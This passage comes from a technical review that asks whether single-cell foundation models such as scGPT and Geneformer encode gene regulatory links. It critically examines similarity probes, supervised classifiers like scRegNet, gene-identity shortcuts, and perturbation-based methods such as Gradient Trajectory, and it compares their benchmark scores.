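The vectors could still contain information about specific links despite the near-zero gain. Cosine similarity detects a link only if the model stores it as closeness between two vectors, so this probe would miss GATA1's targets if the model stored them in some other way.

### Can the vectors show direction?

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether GATA1 regulates KLF1 or KLF1 regulates GATA1. Kendiukhov tested direction separately, with a classifier that used differences between the two genes' vectors in length, squared length and average value. For pairs with a known link, it identified which gene was the transcription factor with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

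This sounds like strong evidence of directed regulation, but the design can detect only properties of single genes. If **x**(A) holds the measurements for gene A, and **w** holds the learned weights, the classifier's score is

**w** · (**x**(A) − **x**(B)) = **w** · **x**(A) − **w** · **x**(B)

The classifier scores each gene separately and picks the one with the higher score, so it would make the same choice even if the two genes had no regulatory link. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the test works by detecting "per-gene transcription-factor propensity". A separate test that classified single genes as transcription factors or targets reached 0.74 to 0.78.

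For most of these pairs, a published list of human TFs would be enough to identify the regulator without a model. The interesting cases are links between two TFs, such as GATA1 and KLF1, because the list can't show which one regulates the other. Kendiukhov does not report these links separately. TFs also tend to have low counts, so it would be useful to know how well expression level alone predicts the direction.

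### Gene roles and specific links

An earlier preprint also suggests that roles are easier to read from the vectors than links are. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, used singular value decomposition, which finds and ranks the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The biological tests cover scGPT's vectors for 195 genes, 51 of them TFs, in immune cells.

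The top-ranked direction mainly separates genes for secreted proteins from genes for proteins that stay inside the cell. The next six directions together distinguish transcription factors from other genes with an average AUROC of 0.744. For specific regulatory links in TRRUST, the best AUROC was 0.602, from directions five to seven in the first layer. The AUROC for these links declined with depth and was no longer significant in the last three layers.

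The 0.602 figure involves no trained classifier, and the unlisted pairs use the same TFs as the links, so familiar TFs cannot explain it, but popular targets still could. Kendiukhov also found it while testing 183 hypotheses and did not correct for the number of tests.

Kendiukhov argues that the residual stream contains regulatory information that attention lacks, because this result survives the kind of control that removed most of the attention signal. But the control here was for co-expression, and the attention signal had also survived that control. A different control, for properties of single genes, removed most of the attention signal.

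### Topology and agreement between models

Kendiukhov then looked for more complicated structure in *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* (2026). A language model proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how gene vectors are arranged, mostly in scGPT. Fewer than 15 survived the strictest controls.

Some hypotheses were about loops, which are rings of neighbouring genes with a gap in the middle. scGPT's vectors had more loop structure than shuffled vectors in at least 11 of 12 layers in each of three tissue sets. When the comparison instead kept each gene's number of neighbours the same, none of 24 tests was significant. The loops may be real features of the vectors, but they are poor evidence of feedback loops in cells.

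A measure of how the distances among three neighbouring genes depart from flat geometry gave a better result. It improved the prediction of regulatory links by 0.026 over ordinary distance, and co-expression explained only about 7% of the improvement in the immune data. It also worked in kidney, which Kendiukhov had not used in the search. However, the tests held out either TFs or targets, never both, and holding out both had nearly eliminated the gain from cosine similarity.

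The largest effect came mostly from databases. In the preprint of *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), Kendiukhov combined geometry with known activation and repression links and took the result as consistent with scGPT having learned the direction and sign of regulation. The published version reports the contribution of each component for one layer in immune cells. Geometry alone reached an AUROC of 0.591 to 0.597. Adding an indicator from DoRothEA raised it to 0.946, and adding signs from TRRUST raised it to 0.975. Those databases also supplied the links to be predicted, and Kendiukhov now writes that the result does not show that the model learned direction independently.

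The study also compared scGPT with Geneformer, using about 320 genes that both models include. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of each model's dimensions that correlate most strongly, gave an average correlation of 0.80. After this alignment, for 72% of genes in one model, the nearest gene in the other was the same gene. Yet 19 other methods matched fewer than 1% of genes, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance. A likely reason is that canonical correlation analysis uses the known gene matches to fit the alignment, whereas many of the other methods do not.

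Agreement was weaker in other comparisons. In the preprint on spectral geometry, alignment with Geneformer's fixed input vectors was not statistically significant. In the *BMC Bioinformatics* study, the two models' scores for the same gene pairs had a correlation of about 0.47.

Kendiukhov considers agreement between independently trained models the strongest evidence that the geometry reflects biology. The geometry probably does reflect biology, but not necessarily regulation. Both models learned from human cells in which the same genes are co-expressed, and that alone could lead them to arrange genes similarly.

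### How this fits with the negative findings

These results conflict less with the negative ones than their titles suggest. In the sparse-autoencoder study, Kendiukhov concluded that the models encode co-expression and pathways rather than causal regulation. The *BMC Bioinformatics* paper interprets closeness between vectors as a sign that genes belong to the same regulatory programme, not that one gene's protein binds near the other gene. Under both interpretations, the vectors can hold useful information about genes, including some that simple expression features miss, without encoding which genes regulate which.

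The positive results also come almost entirely from curated databases. Kendiukhov notes that the geometry has not yet been tested as a predictor of perturbation effects. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) offers some related evidence, though it uses vectors for whole cells rather than distances between genes. It tested Geneformer, scGPT and UCE on knockdown data from K562 and RPE1, with the criteria for success fixed in advance. All three models passed some checks, but none met the criterion for a strong result against a good expression baseline.

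## Classifiers and fine-tuning trained on known regulatory links

A classifier trained on known regulatory links can in principle find links that cosine similarity would miss, because it learns from the examples which parts of the vectors matter. But it can also learn information from the examples that the foundation model never contained.

### Learning from known targets

Training classifiers on known regulatory links predates foundation models. *SIRENE* (Mordelet and Vert, 2008) trained a separate classifier for each TF in *E. coli*. Each classifier compared the expression profiles of the TF's known targets with those of other genes, and gave a high score to new genes that resembled the targets. At 60% precision, SIRENE found 44.5% of the known links, against 7.5% for CLR, the leading unsupervised method. Maetschke and colleagues also found supervised methods more accurate in nearly all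 their tests, even with only a few known targets to train on.

SIRENE does not need the TF's own expression. It recognises a group of genes that behave alike and adds similar genes to it, without measuring the TF's influence on its targets. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* attributes the usual advantage of supervised methods to their ability to model properties of individual genes.

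Mordelet and Vert also found an early case of inflated test scores. Bacteria copy some neighbouring genes into RNA together, as a unit called an operon. These genes have very similar expression and usually share a regulator, so if they are split between the training and test data, the classifier can predict a test gene's regulator just by matching the gene to its neighbour. SIRENE scored much higher with such splits than when each operon was kept entirely in the training or test data.

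With a single-cell foundation model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take TF-gene pairs from a reference network and label them. GATA1–KLF1 gets a 1 because the reference lists it, and GATA1–CD3E gets a 0 if the reference does not.
2. Run cells through the model and record a vector for each gene, usually averaged over the cells.
3. Combine the two vectors of each pair and train a classifier to predict the label.
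4. Test the classifier on pairs left out of training.

The way the vectors are combined limits what the classifier can learn. If a linear classifier receives the two vectors side by side, its score is

**w**₁ · **h**(TF) + **w**₂ · **h**(target)

Each gene contributes separately to the classifier's score, so the classifier can learn that GATA1 has many targets and that KLF1 has many regulators, but not that GATA1 regulates KLF1. *Beyond Gene Reconstruction* (2026) avoids this by also giving the classifier the product of the two genes' vectors, their cosine similarity and the distance between them.

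### Frozen and fine-tuned models

If a classifier succeeds with a frozen foundation model, the model's vectors help to identify links, but possibly only by showing which gene is which. Every gene has its own vector, so a flexible classifier can learn from the training links that GATA1's vector belongs to a gene with many targets, and it could do the same if the vectors were random numbers.

Fine-tuning may help when labels are scarce, and in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, a developer of Geneformer describes this kind of transfer as the model's main purpose. But to show that pretraining contributed, researchers would have to train the same network from random weights on the same labels and find that it does clearly worse.

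The same problem arises with simulated cells. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues pretrained scGPT on 8 million unperturbed cells, then trained it further, together with part of STATE, on data that included a million perturbed cells. The links they recovered could have come from either stage of training.

Plots of a trained classifier's internal vectors are weak evidence too. *Bridging Graph and Pairwise Learning for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) plots targets and non-targets of the TF NRF1 in mouse embryonic stem cells. The two groups overlap in the raw expression data but separate in the classifier's second-to-last layer. A classifier is trained to separate its classes by any available means, so one that had memorised gene names could produce the same plot.

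Fine-tuning directly on regulatory links seems to be rare. In *Gene Regulatory Network Inference from Pre-trained Single-Cell Transcriptomics Transformer*, Kommu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the foundation model scBERT on expression data from the cells they studied. They suggested including known links in the transformer's own fine-tuning as future work.

### scRegNet

The same group's next system, scRegNet, keeps the foundation model frozen. Kommu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of gene regulatory connections with joint single-cell foundation models*, tested it with scBERT, scFoundation and a 20-layer version of Geneformer. The models give each gene a vector of 200, 512 and 896 numbers respectively, which scRegNet averages over all cells in the dataset.

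A graph network supplies a second vector for each gene by starting from the gene's expression data and repeatedly mixing in information from the genes linked to it in the training part of the reference network. scRegNet joins each gene's two vectors, passes the result through a small neural network, and predicts whether the first gene in a pair regulates the second. Training adjusts everything except the foundation model.

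Kommu and colleagues used the seven BEELINE datasets with ChIP-seq references from matching cell types. For each TF, they trained on 67% of the targets and non-targets and tested on the other 33%. The table gives the AUPRC for TFs plus 500 variable genes. GENELink and GNNLink are graph networks that learn from known links without a foundation model.

| Dataset | Guessing | GENIE3 | GENELink | GNNLink | scRegNet with Geneformer |
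|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human embryonic stem cells | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Human liver cells | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mouse dendritic cells | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Mouse embryonic stem cells | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Mouse blood, red-cell line | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mouse blood, granulocyte-macrophage line | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
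| Mouse blood, lymphoid line | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

scRegNet did best in six of the seven datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.89, against 0.83 for GENELink and 0.82 for GNNLink. Geneformer and scFoundation gave nearly the same results, and scBERT was slightly worse.

How much of this comes from the foundation model? Kommu and colleagues report that scRegNet got worse without the foundation model's vectors, and substantially worse without the graph network. Their 2024 paper gives exact figures for scRegNet's predecessor, scTransNet, which uses scBERT:

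| | Stem cells, AUROC | Stem cells, AUPRC | Liver, AUROC | Liver, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scTransNet | 0.880 | 0.595 | 0.870 | 0.780 |
| Without scBERT | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.854 | 0.753 |
| Without the graph network | 0.842 | 0.544 | 0.830 | 0.725 |

scBERT adds 0.02 to 0.03 on each measure. Either part can go without much loss, so the two seem to supply largely the same information, and the identity of each gene is something that both can supply. The ablation also cannot show that the gain depends on pretraining, because it removes scBERT's vectors instead of replacing them with vectors from an untrained model.

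Kommu and colleagues also swapped 1% to 4% of scRegNet's training labels, and scRegNet still outperformed GENELink. This is a mild test because so few wrong labels barely change the share of genes that each TF appears to regulate. A classifier that relies on those shares would also pass.

Their split puts each TF-target pair in either the training set or the test set, but every TF appears in both, and a target held out for one TF can appear in training with another. The test data are therefore not "entirely independent", although they write that the split guarantees this.

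### One TF with most of the links

Suppose a reference lists 100 links among the 500 possible pairs of five TFs and 100 candidate genes. GATA1 has 80 of the links, and the other four TFs have five each. If a classifier learns only that GATA1 has many targets, it will predict a link for every GATA1 pair and no others.

| | Listed links | Unlisted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GATA1 (link predicted) | 80 | 20 |
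| The other four TFs (no link predicted) | 20 | 380 |

The classifier finds 80% of the links with a precision of 80%, and it labels 92% of all pairs correctly. For the AUROC, a listed link outranks an unlisted pair when only the link involves GATA1, which happens in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of comparisons. Another 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23% are ties, which count half:

AUROC = 0.76 + 0.23 / 2 = 0.875

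But the classifier gives all 100 of GATA1's candidates the same score. Its AUROC within any single TF is 0.5, so it can't help choose which gene to test. Splitting each TF's pairs between training and test sets in the same proportions, as Kommu and colleagues did, would not expose the problem, because GATA1 would dominate both sets. A classifier could use the same shortcut for targets if some genes have many regulators.

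Graph networks can learn these counts especially easily because their input includes the training links. The same concern applies to research on drug interactions. *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions* reviews 60 studies and finds that most split drug pairs at random. Only three mention or address the resulting leakage between training and test data.

### What gene names alone achieve

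Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoSEM*, checked whether published methods rely on this shortcut. Their simplest baseline is a logistic regression that receives only the names of the two genes:

log-odds of a link = *a*(TF) + *b*(target) + constant

Two baselines use no expression data. One learns a number for each transcription factor and one for each target. The other, matrix completion, fills gaps in the table of known links using patterns in the rest of the table.

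The table below gives the AUPRC against matched ChIP-seq references. The first number covers new pairs of genes that both appeared in training, and the second covers pairs in which neither did. scGREAT combines expression data with vectors from a language model trained on biomedical text. DeepSEM uses expression data without labels.

| Method | Human stem cells | Human liver | Mouse dendritic | Mouse stem cells |
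|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Gene names only | 0.60 / 0.21 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.33 |
| Matrix completion | 0.64 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.86 / 0.34 |
| scGREAT | 0.64 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.39 |
| GENELink | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.38 |
| DeepSEM | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.34 |

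For genes that appeared in the training data, predictions from gene names alone were nearly as good as scGREAT's in three of the four datasets, and matrix completion matched or beat scGREAT. When neither gene in a pair had appeared in training, the supervised methods performed at about chance.

Cui, Xu and colleagues also found that 89% of the training pairs for the TF TFAP2A were links, compared with 6% for the TF SNAI2. Both the name-only regression and scGREAT tended to predict links for new TFAP2A pairs and no links for new SNAI2 pairs.

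The *InfoSEM* tests did not include scRegNet, but in human stem cells, liver and mouse stem cells, matrix completion's scores of 0.64, 0.84 and 0.86 are close to scRegNet's 0.62, 0.84 and 0.86. The comparison is rough because the genes and splits differ, and GENELink's scores differ by up to 0.08 between the two papers. Still, there is no reason here to think scRegNet predicts these links better than matrix completion, which uses no expression data.

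The number of targets a TF has is partly a biological fact, so a classifier can legitimately use it, but doing so doesn't require a foundation model. The usual split is also unrealistic for ChIP-seq. One experiment covers the whole genome, so a laboratory would rarely know two thirds of a TF's binding sites and need to predict the rest. It would more likely want predictions for a TF that nobody has mapped in that cell type.

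Some information does carry over to new genes. Cui, Xu and colleagues propose InfoSEM, which adds text-based gene vectors to DeepSEM. Without using any labels, it raised the AUPRC for new genes to 0.33 in human stem cells and 0.50 in liver. Random vectors did not help, so the text-based vectors did more than identify each gene. They may partly reflect what biologists had already published about those genes.

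### Fairer negatives and shuffled controls

Cui, Xu and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores by training the supervised methods on equal numbers of true and false pairs for each TF. Scores for familiar genes stayed inflated because some targets still had many more links than others, and scores for new genes did not improve.

Degree-matched negatives are a stricter test because the genes in the false pairs have about as many links as those in the true pairs. But a method that passes this test can still fail on new genes, as Kendiukhov's similarity scores did. There can also be too few false pairs to match every link. In the example above, GATA1 has 80 links but only 20 unlisted candidates, so only 20 links can have their own false pair and the other 60 would have to be discarded.

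A better control is to train and test the classifier on a scrambled network that keeps each gene's number of links. In the example, the classifier would again reach 0.875. Only a higher score on the real network than on the scrambled one is evidence about specific pairs. Shuffling the labels among all pairs is too weak a control, because it also removes GATA1's surplus of links. The score would drop to about 0.5, and a classifier that had learned only to recognise GATA1 would appear to have learned real links.

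Another control gives each gene the vector of a different gene. Kendiukhov shuffled scGPT's vectors this way in the preprint on spectral geometry, to check whether patterns in them depend on which vector belongs to which gene. The same control would suit scRegNet. Shuffled Geneformer vectors would still distinguish the genes but would no longer carry information about the genes they were assigned to, so any remaining benefit would come from telling genes apart.

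### Held-out TFs in BEELINE-KGC

Song and colleagues built BEELINE-KGC to test predictions for TFs with no known targets, the case that laboratories are likely to care about. The benchmark withholds the expression and links of some TFs during training. The method then receives expression data for all genes and ranks every gene as a possible target of each held-out TF. When the benchmark scores one true target, it removes the TF's other known targets from the list so that they cannot lower its rank.

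Song and colleagues also ran the methods on an ordinary split. The table shows Hits@50, the share of true targets ranked in the top 50, for TFs plus 500 variable genes, first with the ordinary split and then with held-out TFs. The random-ranking row is an estimate. In human stem cells, for example, an average TF has 134 targets among 815 genes, leaving about 680 non-targets, so a target lands in the top 50 by chance about 7% of the time.

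| Method | Human stem cells | Human liver | Mouse dendritic | Mouse stem cells | Mouse red-cell line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| CNNC | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.01 |
| GNNLink | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.14 |
| GENELink+ | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.60 / 0.36 |
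| CoDiffGRN | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.41 |

CoDiffGRN, Song and colleagues' own method, ranked first in all five datasets under both splits. With held-out TFs, its score fell in every dataset, by almost half in the red-cell line, and in dendritic cells it did no better than a random ranking. The score of CNNC, an older neural network, fell sharply. But GENELink+ scored about the same in most cases and GNNLink often improved, so holding out TFs did not hurt every method, contrary to what Song and colleagues' account suggests.

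One possible reason is that the target genes can still appear in the training data. A method could rank genes by how many TFs are already known to regulate them and do fairly well for a new TF. The benchmark doesn't include this ranking, so it is unclear how much CoDiffGRN improves on it.

The lowest scores are also suspicious. GENIE3 scored only 0.002 in human stem cells with held-out TFs, far below the 0.07 expected from a random ranking. Its AUROC for this cell type was 0.50 in Kommu and colleagues' tests, so its score should have been near chance. The way the benchmark handles ties or missing scores may penalise some methods.

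scRegNet's lead over earlier graph networks holds for TFs whose targets are partly known, but it hasn't been tested for new TFs because none of the methods in BEELINE-KGC uses a single-cell foundation model. Kommu and colleagues attribute the lead to the foundation model capturing how genes relate to one another in context, but no test has ruled out gene identity as the explanation.

### Frozen vectors on new datasets

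Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*. They took the fixed input-layer vectors of scGPT and another model, scBenchmark, and added the vectors of the two genes in each pair. They trained a small classifier on these sums in one BEELINE dataset and tested it on the others, with equal numbers of true and false pairs, so guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.50.

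With STRING links from human stem cells as training data, the classifier averaged 0.66 for both models. In another test with scBenchmark, Qi and colleagues trained on one kind of reference and tested on the others:

| Training reference | Average AUPRC on the other references |
|---|---|
| STRING | 0.667 |
| General TF-target links | 0.679 |
| Experiments that removed or boosted a TF | 0.521 |
| ChIP-seq, matched cell type | 0.540 |

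The vectors seem to contain some general knowledge about which genes work together or appear together in curated lists. A classifier trained on ChIP-seq or on experiments that altered a TF learned very little that generalized. This is partly because of the method. A sum of two vectors, like a cosine similarity, is the same in either order, so it can't show which gene regulates the other, and the vectors are the same in every cell type.

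Even 0.66 may be too high, because some test pairs may also occur in training. Qi and colleagues define the task as prediction for new genes, but they describe splitting the data by dataset rather than by gene. The two human datasets can share genes, and STRING lists the same links for both. With ten false pairs for every true one, a more realistic mix, the AUPRC for scBenchmark's vectors fell to 0.26, against 0.09 for guessing. Classifiers that used the models' responses to altered inputs instead of these vectors averaged higher on balanced pairs, at 0.74 for scGPT and 0.77 for scBenchmark.

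## Changing a gene's input value and reading the model's response

Researchers can also look for regulation by using the whole model as a stand-in for the cell. They change one gene's value in the input, run the model again, and record what changes in the output. They call this in silico perturbation, or simulated knockout when they switch the gene off, and it imitates a knockdown experiment. Unlike an attention weight, the response reflects every step of the model's calculation.

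### Simulated knockout

Let **x** be the expression values of a cell and M(**x**)ⱼ the model's prediction for gene *j*. Qi and colleagues write the usual knockout score for the effect of gene *i* on gene *j* as

s(*i* → *j*) = M(**x**)ⱼ − M(**x** with gene *i* set to 0)ⱼ

Suppose a model predicts a value of 3.0 for KLF1 in a red-cell precursor, and 2.2 when GATA1's input is set to zero. The score is the difference, 0.8, which suggests that GATA1 activates KLF1. A negative score would suggest repression. Researchers either average the scores over many cells or compute them once from the mean expression profile.

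Setting a gene's value to zero changes the input more when the gene started with a high value than when it was barely detected. If sequencing missed GATA1 in a cell, its value is already zero, so the score is zero for every target. This is a serious drawback for transcription factors, which tend to have low counts. scGPT also drops genes with zero counts during pretraining, so an explicit zero is unlike the model's pretraining inputs.

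Geneformer receives a ranked list of genes without their expression values, so simulating a knockout means deleting the gene from the list. If the list is HBB, KLF1, GATA1, ACTB, deleting GATA1 moves ACTB from fourth place to third. Chen and colleagues then measure the cosine similarity between each remaining gene's vector before and after the deletion. This measures how much the vector changed, but not whether the gene's expression would rise or fall.

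Deletion also changes the input for other genes. As *Mouse-Geneformer* describes, every gene below the deleted one moves up a place. In a list of 3,000 genes, deleting the tenth shifts 2,990 others, while deleting the 2,900th shifts only 100. Some of the response may therefore depend on the deleted gene's rank rather than on what the gene does. *GeneCompass*, which also ranks genes, lowers the gene's expression value and then re-ranks the cell's genes. It simulates knockouts only in cells where the gene ranks in the top half, which would exclude many cells for a weakly expressed TF.

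### What the response measures

The three-gene chain from earlier, A → B → C, shows how far the model's response can differ from what happens in a cell. For a one-unit decrease in one gene, the table compares the true effect on each other gene with the change in the best possible prediction of its value, assuming perfect measurements.

| Gene lowered | Effect in the cell | Change in the best prediction |
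|---|---|---|
| A | B −0.8, C −0.64 | B −0.49, C 0 |
| B | A 0, C −0.8 | A −0.8, C −0.8 |
| C | none | A 0, B −0.49 |

In this example, gene A activates gene B, and B activates gene C. Lowering C has no effect on B in the cell, but it changes the model's prediction for B exactly as much as lowering A does. In a real cell, lowering A would reduce B and then C. In the model, it leaves the prediction for C unchanged, because that prediction depends only on B, and a simulated knockout of A holds all other input values fixed.

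Even a perfect predictor would therefore get the direction of links and the indirect effects wrong. But it would correctly identify A–B and B–C as neighbours and leave out A–C, so its response could still help find direct links if a list of TFs supplied the direction. Noisy measurements weaken this advantage, as they do for other uses of the same predictions.

Another problem is that the formula does not hide gene *j*, so the model receives *j*'s own value and can partly copy it to the output. That would shrink the output's response to every other gene.

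Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a related measure, layer-wise relevance propagation, in their test on simulated cells, which had 128 genes with ten known regulators each. This method traces a prediction backwards through the neural network and divides it among the inputs. The contribution of a gene's normal expression to the predictions for other genes helped a little in identifying the gene's direct targets. It did not show whether the gene raised or lowered their expression, or the total effect of perturbing the gene. Given the chain example, the failure on total effects is expected. The failure on signs is worse, because an ideal predictor of that chain would get the signs right.

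Altered inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data. *CellxPert* (2026) argues that simple edits ignore regulatory mechanisms and produce such inputs, for which the models' vectors become unreliable. A cell with abundant haemoglobin RNA but no GATA1 could be an example. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang fed perturbation responses predicted by Geneformer and three other models into four algorithms that infer causal networks. They conclude that the predictions exaggerate effects and make the network harder to recover.

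### Virtual Value Perturbation and Gradient Trajectory

Qi and colleagues agree that the knockout score measures how much a model relies on one gene to reconstruct another, not causation. But they think the models do contain regulatory knowledge, and in their summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning they write that researchers haven't been querying the models in the right way. They propose querying every gene pair under the same artificial conditions and training a small network, which they call a translator, to convert the responses into predictions of regulatory links.

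In **Virtual Value Perturbation**, they replace the real cell with an artificial one in which every gene has the same base value *b*. They then change gene *i* from *b* to another value *p* and record the response of gene *j*:

e(*i* → *j*; *p*) = M(**v** with gene *i* = *p*)ⱼ − M(**v** with gene *i* = *b*)ⱼ

Here **v** is the artificial cell. Repeating this for several values of *p* gives a list of responses. Suppose the base value is 1 and the model then predicts 1.0 for KLF1. If it predicts 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6 when GATA1 is set to 0, 3 and 5, the list is (−0.1, 0.4, 0.6). Every gene undergoes the same changes, so a TF with low counts is no longer at a disadvantage.

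**Gradient Trajectory** measures how sensitive the prediction is at each level of gene *i*, rather than the effect of a jump:

g(*i* → *j*; *t*) = ∂M(**v** with gene *i* = *b*ₜ)ⱼ / ∂vᵢ

The values *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on cover a range of expression levels. In the example, the slope averages 0.1 between GATA1 values of 0 and 1, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 3 and 5. scGPT normally sorts expression values into bins, which makes such slopes impossible to compute, so Qi and colleagues skip the binning.

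The translator receives the responses from *i* to *j* and from *j* to *i*. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and outputs the probability of a link. The foundation model stays frozen. The combined method trains one translator on each kind of response and averages their outputs before converting them to probabilities.

The two kinds of response are closely related. If the other genes have the same base values in both, the change in a prediction between two levels of gene *i* is the sum of the slopes between those levels. With enough levels, each response could be calculated from the other. A large difference between their results would therefore probably come from the choice of levels or the scale of the numbers, rather than from different biological information.

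*Predictive single cell foundation model for gene regulation and aging* (2026) presents the model Tabula, raises gene A's input value step by step in a real expression profile, and records the prediction for gene B. *what do single cell models already know about perturbations* computes gradients in scVI, a smaller type of model that compresses each cell into a few numbers and reconstructs its expression from them. The gradients recovered known changes in cell state, such as those in brain immune cells that lack the gene Irf8. This supports using gradients to query trained models, but a change in cell state is much broader than a link between two genes.

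### Which references the method predicts

As in the previous section, the main test uses STRING links from human stem cells for training and the other six BEELINE cell types for testing. The table gives the average AUPRC on balanced pairs, for which guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Trained on known links? | scGPT | scBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple knockout | no | 0.569 | 0.584 |
| Attention weights | no | 0.553 | 0.630 |
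| Knockout response plus translator | yes | 0.585 | 0.596 |
| Fixed gene vectors (embeddings) plus translator | yes | 0.662 | 0.663 |
| Virtual Value Perturbation | yes | 0.619 | 0.663 |
| Gradient Trajectory | yes | 0.740 | 0.738 |
| Combined method | yes | 0.743 | 0.768 |

Embeddings, at 0.663, are a fairer comparison for the 0.768 result than simple knockout, at 0.584, because simple knockout had no known links to learn from. Most of the gain over embeddings comes from the gradients, since Virtual Value Perturbation alone did no better than embeddings with scBenchmark and did worse with scGPT.

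The headline figure also depends on the training data. When Qi and colleagues trained on each of the 22 available networks in turn, the combined method averaged 0.699, compared with 0.614 for embeddings and 0.621 for attention weights.

The average hides a large difference between references. These are the approximate ranges across cell types for scBenchmark, with the translator trained on the stem-cell STRING links:

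| Test reference | Simple knockout | Embeddings | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRING | 0.55–0.61 | 0.68–0.80 | 0.88–0.97 |
| General TF-target links | 0.53–0.57 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Experiments that removed or boosted a TF | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ChIP-seq, matched cell type | 0.52–0.68 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.56–0.70 |

The combined method does extremely well on STRING and clearly outperforms embeddings on general links. On the other two references, it has almost no advantage over embeddings or even simple knockout. With scGPT, the gradients did worse than simple knockout in three of the ChIP-seq datasets. Because 12 of the 19 test networks contain STRING or general links, the average mostly reflects the references on which the method works.

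The gradients seem to extract the associations in STRING very well, but that is not the same as finding which TF regulates which gene. On the benchmark's most direct test of regulation, the experiments that altered a TF, the combined method scored 0.576 and embeddings scored 0.578.

The ChIP-seq results may be weak because the combined method uses no expression data from the cell type in question, so a gene pair gets essentially the same score in a stem cell and a liver cell. Qi and colleagues present not needing this data as an advantage because the method can make predictions without any measurements. They acknowledge that regulation depends on context and say that they are isolating the part that does not change.

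These two references are also imperfect, and the experiments that altered a TF cover only 34 TFs in one cell type, so low scores on them do not prove that the models lack regulatory knowledge. But because the scores are low, the evidence for such knowledge comes mainly from references that a model could match by learning which genes work together.

### Results when links are rare

Qi and colleagues also varied the number of false pairs per true pair in both training and testing. The table shows the average AUPRC for scBenchmark.

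| False pairs per true pair | Guessing | Trained knockout response | Embeddings | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.596 | 0.663 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.292 | 0.352 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.208 | 0.264 | 0.413 |

When there are ten false pairs for every true pair, the combined method's AUPRC is about four and a half times that of guessing, and its relative lead over embeddings is larger than on balanced pairs. Its AUROC stays at about 0.705 as the share of false pairs grows, so AUPRC falls because true links are rarer, not because the ranking is worse.

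Real networks can be even sparser. The stem-cell STRING network has about 41 unlisted pairs for every link. A cut-off with 41% precision at ten false pairs per true one would have only about 15% precision on that network.

### Genes that recur across datasets

The benchmark splits the data by dataset rather than by gene, so it does not establish the conference summary's claim that the approach works "even for entirely new genes it has never encountered before". The foundation model must also already have a vector for each gene queried.

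The training and test data probably share many genes. *Predicting gene regulatory links from single-cell RNA-seq data using graph neural networks* (Mao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists 343 TFs in the STRING network for human stem cells and 409 in the one for human liver cells. If both were random draws from the roughly 1,600 human TFs, about 88 would appear in both. The true number is probably higher, because TFs that vary in expression and have known associations are more likely to be in each list.

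Recurring genes are a particular problem for this method. Because the responses come from an artificial cell, the same gene pair produces the same or nearly the same numbers in every dataset. STRING also labels the pair the same way in both human cell types, so the translator's test set can contain near copies of its training examples.

Testing on mouse genes does not remove the problem. Most mouse genes have a human orthologue, a gene descended from the same ancestral gene. The code repository *UGRN*, by simpleshinobu, supplies a single gene vocabulary for the human and mouse datasets. scGPT was pretrained on human data, so it presumably represents a mouse gene by the vector of its human orthologue. STRING also transfers evidence between species through orthologues, so the labels for the two species will often agree too. The combined method reached an AUPRC of up to 0.936 when Qi and colleagues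 trained it on one species and tested it on the other, but many of the test genes may have already appeared in training under the same name.

Repetition probably does not explain everything. Embeddings also recur across datasets and identify each gene, yet they did much worse. The results of training on one kind of reference and testing on the others also suggest that gradients contain something more:

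| Training reference | Embeddings | Gradient Trajectory | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRING | 0.667 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| General TF-target links | 0.679 | 0.719 | 0.743 |
| Experiments that removed or boosted a TF | 0.521 | 0.678 | 0.675 |
| ChIP-seq, matched cell type | 0.540 | 0.702 | 0.672 |

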